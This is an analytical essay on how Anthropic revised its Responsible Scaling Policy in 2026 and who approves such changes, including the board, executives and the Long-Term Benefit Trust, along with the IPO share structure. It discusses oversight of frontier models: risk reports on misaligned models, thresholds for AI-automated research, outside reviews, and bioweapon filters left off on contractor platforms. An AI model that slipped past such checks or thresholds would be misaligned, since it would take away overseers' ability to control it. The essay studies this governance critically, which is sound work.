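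Even so, Anthropic could have kept the old promise and relied on the exception for competitors that it had added in 2024. It would then have had to argue, when the time came, that a competitor was really forcing it to use the exception. Karnofsky said this would not obviously have been wrong. His main objection was that staff would have had to follow two incompatible plans: a list of achievable goals and a list of protections that the company did not expect to build in time. He also doubted that invoking the exception would cause much public alarm. Other developers might instead learn that they could drop a safety commitment when it became inconvenient.

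GovAI reaches a similar conclusion. It thinks an exception based on competitors would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot, and it prefers an openly weaker policy to a strict one that the company would not follow. The drawback is that Anthropic relaxed its default before the situation it feared had occurred, whereas under the exception it would have kept the stricter rule until then.

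Karnofsky also says the rewrite was primarily meant to correct design flaws in the old policy, a reason that has less to do with competitors. If Anthropic concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the old policy required protections against state-backed attackers. He thought the company could not put these in place in time without pausing development, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, but he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result.

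The problem is real, but removing the penalty is only one way to deal with it. Another is to give the judgment to people who would lose nothing from an unwelcome answer. Anthropic moved toward this by planning outside reviews of its Risk Reports, but version 3.0 required them only for highly capable models, and only if the public report left out information that a safety researcher would need. Karnofsky would have preferred a somewhat lower capability threshold, and says the one chosen partly reflects a lack of time.

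Karnofsky's account also differs from the official one, which treats competition as a collective-action problem. Such a problem resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing but all would prefer that everyone slow down. Karnofsky does not think this describes AI in 2026, because some companies near the front would treat another's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, promises that depend on competitors' restraint will achieve little, and only regulation could slow those companies down. GovAI argues that Anthropic's own reasoning should therefore lead it to push harder for regulation than it had by March 2026. In October, Anthropic set itself a goal of publishing policy options for governing the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, or explaining why it had decided not to.

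Anthropic's conduct since the rewrite partly tests the argument. The company had its first Mythos-class models, a new and more capable generation, in February 2026, but only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them until June. Anthropic then released them generally, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the wait had probably lost the company a significant part of a several-month lead, according to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

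Anthropic was therefore able to delay a product on its own for four months and remain a leading developer, which counts against any broad claim that competition makes unilateral restraint pointless. But it had delayed general release, not training, so it could keep studying and using the models itself. Halting development would have set it back more, and the argument was mainly about such a halt. By Amodei's account, the company also chose these delays because it thought them right, whereas the old RSP would have required it to wait.

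### How Anthropic made the decision

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP, and advised the Responsible Scaling Officer. The next month, he began to push for what became version 3.0. He would go on to lead that rewrite, and was already arguing for a different approach when Anthropic adopted versions 2.1 and 2.2. Version 2.1 introduced the threshold for state weapons programs. Karnofsky later wrote that he saw no plausible way to build the protections for it in time without a pause or something close to it. For almost a year, there was no public sign that Anthropic might drop its pause commitment.

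The RSP's usual change clause applied to the rewrite, so the board had to approve it. TIME broke the news on the day the policy took effect, in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), and reported that the board's approval was unanimous. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it had not made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

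This is better evidence than exists for the three earlier amendments, for which Anthropic published no vote. It means the directors chosen by the Trust supported the rewrite along with everyone else. The Trust appears to have appointed three of the six directors by then, one short of a majority. But a unanimous vote can follow an easy discussion or months of bargaining over a draft. Amodei was also both one of the two people who propose changes and a director who votes on them.

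In a widely read summary, Semafor quoted an unnamed board member as writing that the new system was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". This was most likely Karnofsky, who uses a very similar phrase, "binding ourselves to the mast", several times in his post. He describes himself there as an adviser reporting to the Responsible Scaling Officer, not as a director. If Semafor did misdescribe him, the remark shows what the lead drafter thought and is not evidence about the board.

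Neither the policy nor Karnofsky's account records the Trust's view of the rewrite. If Anthropic followed its rules, the board consulted the trustees. They may have supported the rewrite, opposed it or asked for changes, but a formal objection would not have stopped it.

More is known about the discussion among staff and outside readers. Karnofsky showed people previews of the policy and received many questions about how different audiences would understand it. He reports a fair amount of debate, particularly inside Anthropic, about whether the new goals would motivate the company as strongly as the threat of having to stop. He also says that people often accepted the changes but were sad about them. He doesn't name anyone who opposed the rewrite, or credit any part of the final text to a trustee, a director or an objecting employee.

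Karnofsky calls the revision process "very long and effortful" and cites this to rebut the idea that Anthropic can revise its commitments whenever it likes. He wished it had gone much faster, and would like future revisions to meet less friction. The slow pace might be a sign of resistance, but he does not say where the friction came from. The board may have asked for more evidence, executives may have disagreed, or the team may have needed a year to design two new kinds of document and write the first examples. Only the first would show that the approving body slowed the change.

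It is also unclear whether the directors knew, when they voted, how capable the next models were. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in the same month that the board's decision took effect. Karnofsky denies that high risk from current systems prompted the rewrite, and he worked on it for a year, which supports his denial. The directors' knowledge would still matter, because they were deciding whether the company would have to wait for safeguards on models like these.

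### Roadmap goals that nobody has to approve

Version 3.0 moved much of Anthropic's planning for future safeguards into the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Karnofsky wanted the Roadmap's goals to be ambitious but achievable, since he thought ASL-3 had worked partly because staff could see how to reach it. He credits that standard with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak, which required cooperation from many teams with other priorities. He writes that the ASL-4 requirements had no such effect because they were so daunting that teams could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope.

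The board, the Trust and all full-time employees see the full Roadmap, but neither the board nor the Trust has to approve it. The public version leaves out some details. Anthropic keeps a dated log of changes and, in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, archives the original wording of goals it has completed or meaningfully altered. Outsiders can therefore follow changes to the Roadmap more easily than some past changes to the RSP.

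The log shows how Anthropic has used this freedom. None of the twelve entries it had made by 19 October 2026 mentions approval by the board or the Trust. In May the company postponed the first phase of a security research project from 15 May to 30 September to free staff for broader security improvements. In October it judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of that phase. It had built a prototype of its key systems under extreme security practices and tested how much those practices would slow down work, but had given less attention to the matching physical security.

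On the same day, Anthropic retired its main alignment goal, which was to keep its models in line with the published document describing their intended character and values. It had met several parts of the goal, but it had tested its own alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It had also stopped routine checks on samples of training data after they found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The company promised to think further about which alignment goals would be most useful. This looks like a mixture of learning and falling short. Anthropic has promised to try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot meet it. Applying that promise depends on telling the two apart, and Anthropic made that judgment itself.

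The company also finished some work early. It had aimed to build an internal system by January 2027 that found jailbreaks better than the outside participants in its bug bounty program, who are paid to find such flaws. In October it reported that an automated system had beaten the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Karnofsky had predicted that fear of public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews would be enough to get goals done, even without the threat of a halt to training. This result is consistent with his prediction, though one success does not show that these pressures would work for a goal that conflicted with a product launch.

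Anthropic can also change the substance of commitments summarized in the RSP by postponing or retiring goals in its Roadmap, which doesn't require amending the RSP and so doesn't require a board vote. In a footnote to the RSP's table of plans, Anthropic explains that the company column only summarizes commitments made elsewhere in the policy and in related documents. Much of the plan for automated research, including the security projects and the monitoring of AI development, corresponds to Roadmap goals. GovAI suggested that the company could have limited its freedom to change these goals by committing to minimum staffing or spending for them.

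### One model, two routes

Risk Reports replaced the earlier check on whether a model had the required safeguards. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Each must explain how much risk remains after safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. Reports that rely on comparisons with competitors go through a different approval process from ordinary ones.

Suppose Anthropic has a model that can significantly help a team of experts design a new biological weapon, but staff find that its filters and access controls work well and conclude that the remaining risk is very low. Internal experts write the report on this assessment, and a separate group of reviewers looks for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is good enough and whether the company goes ahead. After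 approving it, they share the report, the reviewers' comments and their decision with the board and the Trust. A trustee who thinks the tests were too easy can object, but the RSP gives the Trust no vote at this stage. The RSP gives the board no vote either, though the board has its general authority over the chief executive.

In the second case, the model is the same, but staff find that a well-funded group could get around the filters. They conclude that AI systems of this kind already pose a high risk across the industry. They also find that two competitors offer equally capable models with weaker filters. An attacker whom Anthropic turned away could use either, so staff argue that releasing the model would add little to the danger. Anthropic must describe what it knows of competitors' abilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its assessment, the benefits of continuing, and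 what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Because the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can't approve the report alone. The board and the Trust must both approve it explicitly, so either can block it.

Under version 2.2, the process would probably have been different. If the model had crossed the higher weapons threshold before stronger safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have had to hold it back, invoke the exception for competitors, or ask the board to amend the policy. The Trust would have had at most a right to give its view. The rewrite therefore gave the trustees a veto over one kind of argument for taking a serious risk, but removed the rule that made waiting the default.

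The veto covers a narrow set of decisions. Anthropic must provide the extra information when industry-wide risk is high and its decision rests "partly" on a comparison with competitors, but it needs the two approvals only when the comparison plays a "major role". GovAI's summary of the approval rule uses the lower standard, which makes the veto sound broader than it is. If staff described the remaining risk as low and mentioned competitors only as a supporting point, the report would go through the ordinary process. The RSP does not name anyone to decide what counts as major, so the decision may fall to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two executives whose authority the rule limits.

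This leaves a milder form of the incentive that Karnofsky wanted to remove. Executives who want to avoid a joint vote have a reason to prefer a report that finds low absolute risk, although the opposite finding now leads to a vote rather than a halt. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on misaligned models in high-stakes settings on eight claims about absolute risk, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. This is the ordinary kind of argument, which does not require the approval of the board and the Trust.

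The timing of the joint approval is another weakness. Anthropic does not have to publish a Risk Report with each new model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the previous analysis, which can appear in the technical document released with the model. But the joint approval applies to a Risk Report. If a release between reports relied on a comparison with competitors, Version 3.0 does not make clear whether Anthropic would need the approval before the release or could get it with the next report months later.

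The board and the Trust might also have to vote without the results of an outside review. In version 3.0, Anthropic planned to send a report to external reviewers within a week of giving it to the two bodies, and to ask for public comments within 30 days. It hoped the review would be finished before they considered the report, but did not require this. The company chose reviewers in consultation with the board and the Trust, and did not give the Trust the power to approve them until later in 2026.

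Version 3.0 gave the Trust one power that it could use alone. A report on a highly capable model needs outside review if any one of the Trust, the board, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer judges the public version to be "significantly redacted". The Trust could therefore trigger a review even if the other three thought it unnecessary, but it could not use this power to stop a release.

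### Critics and replies

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the GovAI analysis, first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more favorable as they studied it. They still think that ending the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have drawn more public attention than publishing a worrying report. But they had already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they value the new reports, especially because these also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They would have liked Anthropic to require board approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability, which would have given the board a vote on the most dangerous models whatever the executives argued.

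Chris Painter, METR's policy director, who had read an early draft with Anthropic's permission, told TIME that the change was understandable but a bad sign. He thought it showed that Anthropic was moving into a kind of triage because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He welcomed the emphasis on open reporting, but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Risk Reports only partly address this concern. Anthropic must still discuss in them whether a model has crossed the capability thresholds, but crossing one no longer obliges it to stop.

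Other critics were more concerned with whether Anthropic would keep its word. Many people had understood the pause commitment as binding, and GovAI faults the company for failing to correct them. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression, though he points out that the policy had always allowed for revision and exceptions. He believes that no leading AI company would pause for long on its own because of a policy like this, and he would rather they admit it. He also objects to treating every loosening as dishonorable, since that would make companies afraid to fix their mistakes. That is reasonable up to a point, but people had relied on the old promise partly because Anthropic had presented it as hard to abandon, and they now have less reason to rely on the commitments that replaced it.

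GovAI also worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything like the Roadmap or the Risk Reports. Karnofsky hopes they will copy the whole rewrite, including those documents. He concedes that the RSP does little to guarantee that the documents will be good, and expects outsiders to put pressure on companies by comparing what they publish.

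The dispute returned in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI included version 3.0 in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. He objected that the company had given up its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei replied by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying the release of the Mythos-class models, and defended the rewrite as necessary flexibility. The reply is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes makes large sacrifices for safety, but it does not answer Calvin's objection, which was about what the company has to do when its leaders would prefer to go ahead.

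By then Amodei was also calling for the industry to slow down. In September he announced permanent access for outside evaluators, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. In November he added that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström dismissed this as hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), comparing it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers per hour while driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

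Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, though he still regards a halt to AI development as neither feasible nor desirable. This resembles the promise the company removed in February, but it appears in an essay by the chief executive, who can withdraw it without a board vote or consulting the Trust.

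## Anthropic's later 2026 amendments and the Trust's new powers

Anthropic amended the RSP four more times in the four and a half months after the February rewrite. The rules for approving an amendment stayed the same. The table is based mainly on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Took effect | Days since last version | Main changes | Effect | Who prompted it |
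|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | 37 | Explains what doubling the pace of AI progress means; confirms that Anthropic may pause even when no rule requires it | Mostly clarifies | Readers of version 3.0 |
| 3.2 | 29 April | 27 | Gives the Trust powers over outside reviews and a right to regular briefings | Tightens | Not stated |
| 3.3 | 26 May | 27 | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons; changes when Anthropic must analyze a single model | Mixed, mostly looser | Not stated |
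| 3.4 | 8 July | 43 | Makes the automated-research threshold harder to reach; reduces the number of staff who must receive unredacted Risk Reports; requires Anthropic to disclose redactions | Mixed, mostly looser | Issues raised "in discussion", with no names |

The versions up to 3.0 took effect 392, 167, 44 and 286 days after the ones they replaced, an average of 222 days. The average for the next four was about 34 days. Anthropic has therefore amended the policy often, even for small matters, despite needing board approval. If the board met only once a quarter, it would have had to approve some of these versions between meetings, or several at once.

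The intervals between versions do not show how long the board or the Trust spent on each one, because work on a version can begin before the previous one takes effect. Karnofsky started pushing for version 3.0 about a year before it appeared, but Anthropic adopted two smaller amendments in the meantime, so it came 286 days after version 2.2. The trustees may have discussed their new powers for months before April, or they may have first seen the draft a few days before the board voted.

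Anthropic appears to have published no later version by early December. If so, the current text has gone unchanged for at least 150 days, and the monthly changes in the spring may have been corrections to a new document that has since become stable.

### Redefining faster AI research

Two of the four amendments changed the threshold for models that automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. The same threshold defines "highly capable" models, so making it harder to reach means that Anthropic's duty to get outside reviews and its conditional promises to delay development take effect later.

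Anthropic reported that readers were unsure what version 3.0 meant by compressing two years of AI progress into one. The phrase could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and gave an example. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the overall gain is ninefold. Fitting two such years into one would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which doubling research effort would not necessarily achieve.

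Version 3.1 also changed the baseline, so that Anthropic would now compare actual progress with the progress it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research. Anthropic described the amendment as mostly clarification, but acknowledged in the changelog that it had made "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

Version 3.4 added a second comparison, under which progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Suppose that pace was a ninefold gain a year, and that without AI tools this year's gain would have fallen to threefold. If the tools bring it back up to ninefold, they have doubled the rate of progress, because a ninefold gain equals two threefold gains in a row. That would be fast enough under version 3.1, but version 3.4 would require an 81-fold gain. Continuing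 the trend must also now seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration, whereas under version 3.1 it was enough that it "could".

Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which better AI produces still better AI at an increasing pace. That may not happen if other factors slow research down as much as AI speeds it up. This is a fair point about speed, but a company in that position would already depend heavily on AI for its research, and progress could jump if the other obstacles disappeared. The threshold partly covers this dependence, because a model also crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

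Anthropic made the July change as its models were becoming more useful for this work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. This suggests that its models had not met the April wording's speed requirement either, so there is no sign that the amendment spared Anthropic from declaring the threshold crossed.

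### A narrower weapons threshold

Version 3.3 changed the danger threshold for models that could help create new chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" attackers make and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new one covers models that can substitute for scarce human expertise, so that a well-funded team including recent PhDs from leading programs could design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of the world's few hundred best specialists.

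The new threshold is looser in one respect, because a model can help attackers without replacing a leading specialist. Saving an expert months of work, for instance, could count as significant help but not as a substitute for the expert. However, Anthropic also tightened the threshold by lowering the scale of harm from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it or worse. It also measures a model's contribution against what attackers could do with only the best models of 2023. Otherwise, each new model might seem to add little because the previous one was already dangerous.

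The change may have affected Anthropic's next assessment. In August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic said its models might significantly help relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. They might not have met the old threshold either, since it required a greater catastrophe. If they had, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge this in its Risk Report and extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses.

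Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the new scenario was a reasonable main concern but worried that Anthropic would now look only at that path. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he predicted that if a model technically crossed a company's threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He accepted that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but wanted a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a model is about to trigger them. He also expected companies to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it fell below the threshold. His criticism is mainly about whether thresholds set in advance still bind the companies.

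Anthropic also changed the rules for models that appear between Risk Reports. It used to have to produce a separate analysis whenever it released a model significantly more capable than any in the latest report. It now compares the new model with every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public, which avoids repeating the work for similar models. For models used only inside the company, version 3.1 required an analysis if they posed significant new risks of any kind listed in the RSP. By version 3.4, only risks from misalignment and automated research triggered that requirement.

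Anthropic has found a weapons risk outside its public products, which weakens the case for leaving out weapons on the grounds that the main danger comes from customers. From May 2025 to April 2026, The Next Web reports, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that employed them could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, but concluded that it was more likely than it had thought to have other undetected problems of this kind.

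### The Trust's powers over outside reviews

Version 3.2 is the only one of the four amendments devoted to governance. Before it, the trustees could require an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if Anthropic itself had concluded that a model in the report was highly capable.

They can now request a review of any Risk Report, or part of one, whatever the model's abilities, and Anthropic commits to carrying it out. The reviewers receive all the information except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They assess whether the report contains enough evidence, whether its reasoning is sound and whether the redactions are justified, and they recommend ways to reduce the risk. GovAI found that the Risk Reports rely largely on Anthropic's own account of itself, a weakness that these reviews partly address.

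The review can be public or private, and Anthropic does not specify who decides. A private review could give the trustees an independent opinion while outsiders see only the company's account. In a public review, the reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

Anthropic must also get the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, but still only consults the board. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and they should not depend entirely on the company and its peers for their income or reputation. The Trust's approval guards against a reviewer who formally meets these conditions but is known to be lenient. The trustees can reject a candidate but have no formal right to nominate one.

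The third change is a commitment to brief the trustees regularly, with no set frequency, on model training, tests, safeguards and risk analyses. Anthropic says this "formalizes" the requirement, which suggests that briefings were already happening. The briefings cover more of the technical work than the quarterly reports the Trust received under the first RSP. The current quarterly updates on possible breaches of the RSP still go only to the board.

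It is not known whether the Trust asked for these changes. Anthropic credited readers with prompting version 3.1 but credited no one with prompting version 3.2, which took effect 64 days after the rewrite. The trustees may have requested stronger powers when the board consulted them about version 3.0. If so, this would be the clearest case of the Trust changing the policy. But the idea could equally have come from staff who had just prepared the first Risk Report and seen how outside review worked.

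### Whether the Trust has used them

The Trust had not requested an outside review by mid-August, according to The Next Web and Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz thought the August report was fairly good news overall because Anthropic had disclosed so much, but wrote that if he were a trustee, he would at least request an outside review next time.

There were good reasons to ask for one in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic had also revised its February assessment of its models' risk because that assessment had not considered the contractor platforms. Before publishing, Anthropic had its own model Mythos 5 check the draft against internal messages, documents and code.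 The review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was especially informative about alignment. It also reported that senior staff had disagreed over whether to raise the risk level. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair but published the report without addressing them in more detail.

A review by one of the company's own models is not independent, and an outside reviewer could have judged whether the redaction was necessary. But the trustees may have had good reason not to request an outside review. They receive the report and the internal comments on it, and may have been satisfied with those. They may also have preferred to raise concerns in a briefing, or have known that Anthropic was already arranging a review. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a post on the forum LessWrong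 about a later model, mentions that SecureBio had reported on a recent Anthropic Risk Report, but does not say who requested that work.

On 8 May, nine days after version 3.2 took effect, METR (2026) published its review of the February report's section on automated research. METR issued an original and an updated version, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines anticipated in the update. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had seen a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It noted that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's own tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

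METR had probably begun this work before the Trust gained the right to approve reviewers. Its review appeared more than two months after the month in the report's title, which shows a limit of the new powers. The trustees ordinarily receive a Risk Report only after executives have approved it, so a review they request can lead to corrections or later restrictions, but requesting it does not suspend the decision. Their power to request a review applies only to Risk Reports, so they cannot use it to demand a review of the separate analysis that Anthropic publishes when it releases a stronger model between reports.

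Reviewers can also miss problems that the company missed. Someone checking the February report's reasoning might have asked about the contractor platforms, but would have had no particular reason to.

Anthropic still only has to consult the trustees about amendments to the RSP. It describes the Trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", but apart from using its power to elect directors, the Trust can check amendments only by giving advice.

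Amendments determine what the reviewers assess. Anthropic gave the Trust the power to refuse a reviewer for the weapons section of a Risk Report, then four weeks later adopted a new weapons threshold that the Trust could not refuse. If the trustees had requested a review of that section in August, the reviewer could have criticized the new definition, but Anthropic would still have used it to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

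### Fewer readers for the full Risk Report

Employees are another check on these reports. Version 3.1 required Anthropic to share the final, unredacted report with all staff who had regular security clearance, so many people could compare it with the public one and object if something important was missing. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to show the full text to at least 200 employees, while the rest of the staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted copy.

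Anthropic said that some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grows. This concern is reasonable, since a description of a security weakness could help someone exploit it. A misleading omission would also still be hard to hide from two hundred people. But Anthropic does not say how it will choose them or require that they come from different teams. If they are mostly managers and people who worked on the report, they will be less likely to challenge it than a broad section of the staff. The board and the Trust still receive the report itself.

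The same amendment made it easier to divide an outside review among several organizations, as long as at least one of them reads each part. A biosecurity group can then assess the weapons section without judging the evidence on automated research. But no single reviewer has to read the whole report, so reviewers might not notice when a failure described in one section undermines an argument in another.

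Under version 3.4, Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in the public report and try to give a brief reason for it, which it said it had already done in its previous report. The amendment also allows a report to describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic used all 30 days for the report it published on 14 August, which covered the period up to 15 July. Mowshowitz said that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now felt long.

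### Checking whether Anthropic consulted the Trust

The changelog entries for the four amendments do not mention a board vote or the Trust's view. The roughly annual third-party review of Anthropic's procedures could supply this information. But the company does not commit to publishing the result, and its page of updates did not mention a completed review as of 26 May 2026.

The reviewer would need to see board minutes or the messages that accompanied each draft to confirm that Anthropic consulted the Trust. The company does not list its "main" procedural commitments, so the reviewer might not examine the rule on amendments. Anthropic does not define consultation or set a minimum time for the trustees to consider a draft. It does not require the trustees to reply in writing or the board to record their advice. A reviewer could therefore find Anthropic compliant whether the trustees had studied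 a draft for a month or received it the evening before the vote. The Trust's new right to approve reviewers covers only those who review Risk Reports, so it does not apply to this reviewer.

The trustees know whether Anthropic consulted them, and they have a regular opportunity to comment in public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, assesses the company's progress toward its mission under five headings, including whether the technical problems of AI safety are solved and whether the law supports safe practice. It ends, before the appendix, with a two-page commentary from the Trust. Two pages leave little room to discuss each amendment, but the trustees can say whether the board took their advice, which a review of procedure cannot establish.

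## Anthropic's stock market listing: who appoints and can overrule the approvers

Anthropic's board must approve every change to the RSP but only has to consult the Trust. The trustees therefore influence the policy mainly through their power to elect and remove most of the directors who vote on it. The documents Anthropic filed when it sold shares to the public in November 2026 describe in much more detail than before who chooses the directors and the trustees, and who can overrule them.

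### The Trust as Anthropic designed it

The Trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in Anthropic's 2021 investment documents. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time to rework its legal structure. Anthropic explained the new structure in 2023 by arguing that, under ordinary company law, only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so directors have good reason to put stockholders' financial interests first, even when a decision could badly harm people outside the company.

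Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors balance stockholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic thought this was not enough, because it lets directors consider the public but doesn't make them answer to anyone who represents it, so it created the Trust. The Trust is a purpose trust, which pursues an aim instead of holding property for particular people. It shares the company's aim of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. It owns a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. The number was to grow with time and with the money Anthropic raised, and to reach a majority of the board within four years. Investors got one seat of their own.

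Anthropic did not expect the Trust to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. The company's example of an issue that should concern the Trust was whether leaders had an incentive to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks rather than race to be first to market. A proposal to weaken the RSP would clearly raise that issue.

The board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees have since selected their own successors "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company said when one of them joined. The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and do not share in its profits.

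Because the Trust was an experiment, Anthropic also left ways to change it. The Trust's outside lawyers described three in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023):

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
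- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this a failsafe that protects stockholders, and the required supermajority grows over time.

Under that design, the second route closed in February 2026. Since then, the Trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

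### The argument that the Trust is powerless

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices on the site AI Lab Watch, wrote *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* in response to the failsafe. Stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, and Anthropic had published neither the Trust agreement nor the size of the supermajority needed to do so. Stein-Perlman argued that the company had therefore not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The Trust is only useful if it can act against people with a lot of money at stake. Stein-Perlman added that even a well-intentioned agreement could easily leave the trustees weak in practice.

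One reply is that any new institution needs a way to correct mistakes. Five people whom nobody outside can remove might misuse their position, so a power to overrule them, with a high threshold for using it, is a reasonable check. Another reply is that the Trust is a backstop that becomes important when the company drifts from its mission, so a lack of visible intervention does not prove that it is weak.

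Both replies depend on who makes up the supermajority. If a few large investors hold enough shares, an activist fund could persuade them to remove the Trust, replace the managers with people who care only about profit, and sell at a higher price. Requiring agreement from many independent stockholders, or counting votes by the square root of each holding, would make this harder. Under the square-root rule, someone with 10,000 shares would have only ten times as many votes as someone with 100.

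In October 2026, a few weeks before the listing, the forum user Loops examined the company's charter, as amended in September, and found no provision that let other stockholders override the Trust (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). Converting the Trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several share classes. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

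Anthropic filed that agreement on 26 October with its plans for the listing. Making it public answered Stein-Perlman's complaint about secrecy, and the filed documents confirm that the Trust has a legal right to elect directors. The Trust can still be overruled, but the people best placed to do so are no longer the ones Stein-Perlman had in mind.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with the US securities regulator, divides its stock into five classes.

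| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary stockholders | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
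| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote covers most matters put to stockholders, including the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. The founders' single share decides this vote, however many new shares the company issues. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's warning that ordinary holders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, so together they control somewhat more than 50.1% of the vote.

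Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic with Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. If a majority of the seven cannot agree on how to use their special share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so ordinary stockholders would decide. The founders' share expires after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the founders' company, while the Trust's share has no expiry date.

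Before the listing, common stockholders elected two directors and investors with preferred shares elected a third. The general vote now fills all three seats, so the founders control who holds them. Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% after the offering, by Zinner's account, but neither stake carries a general vote.

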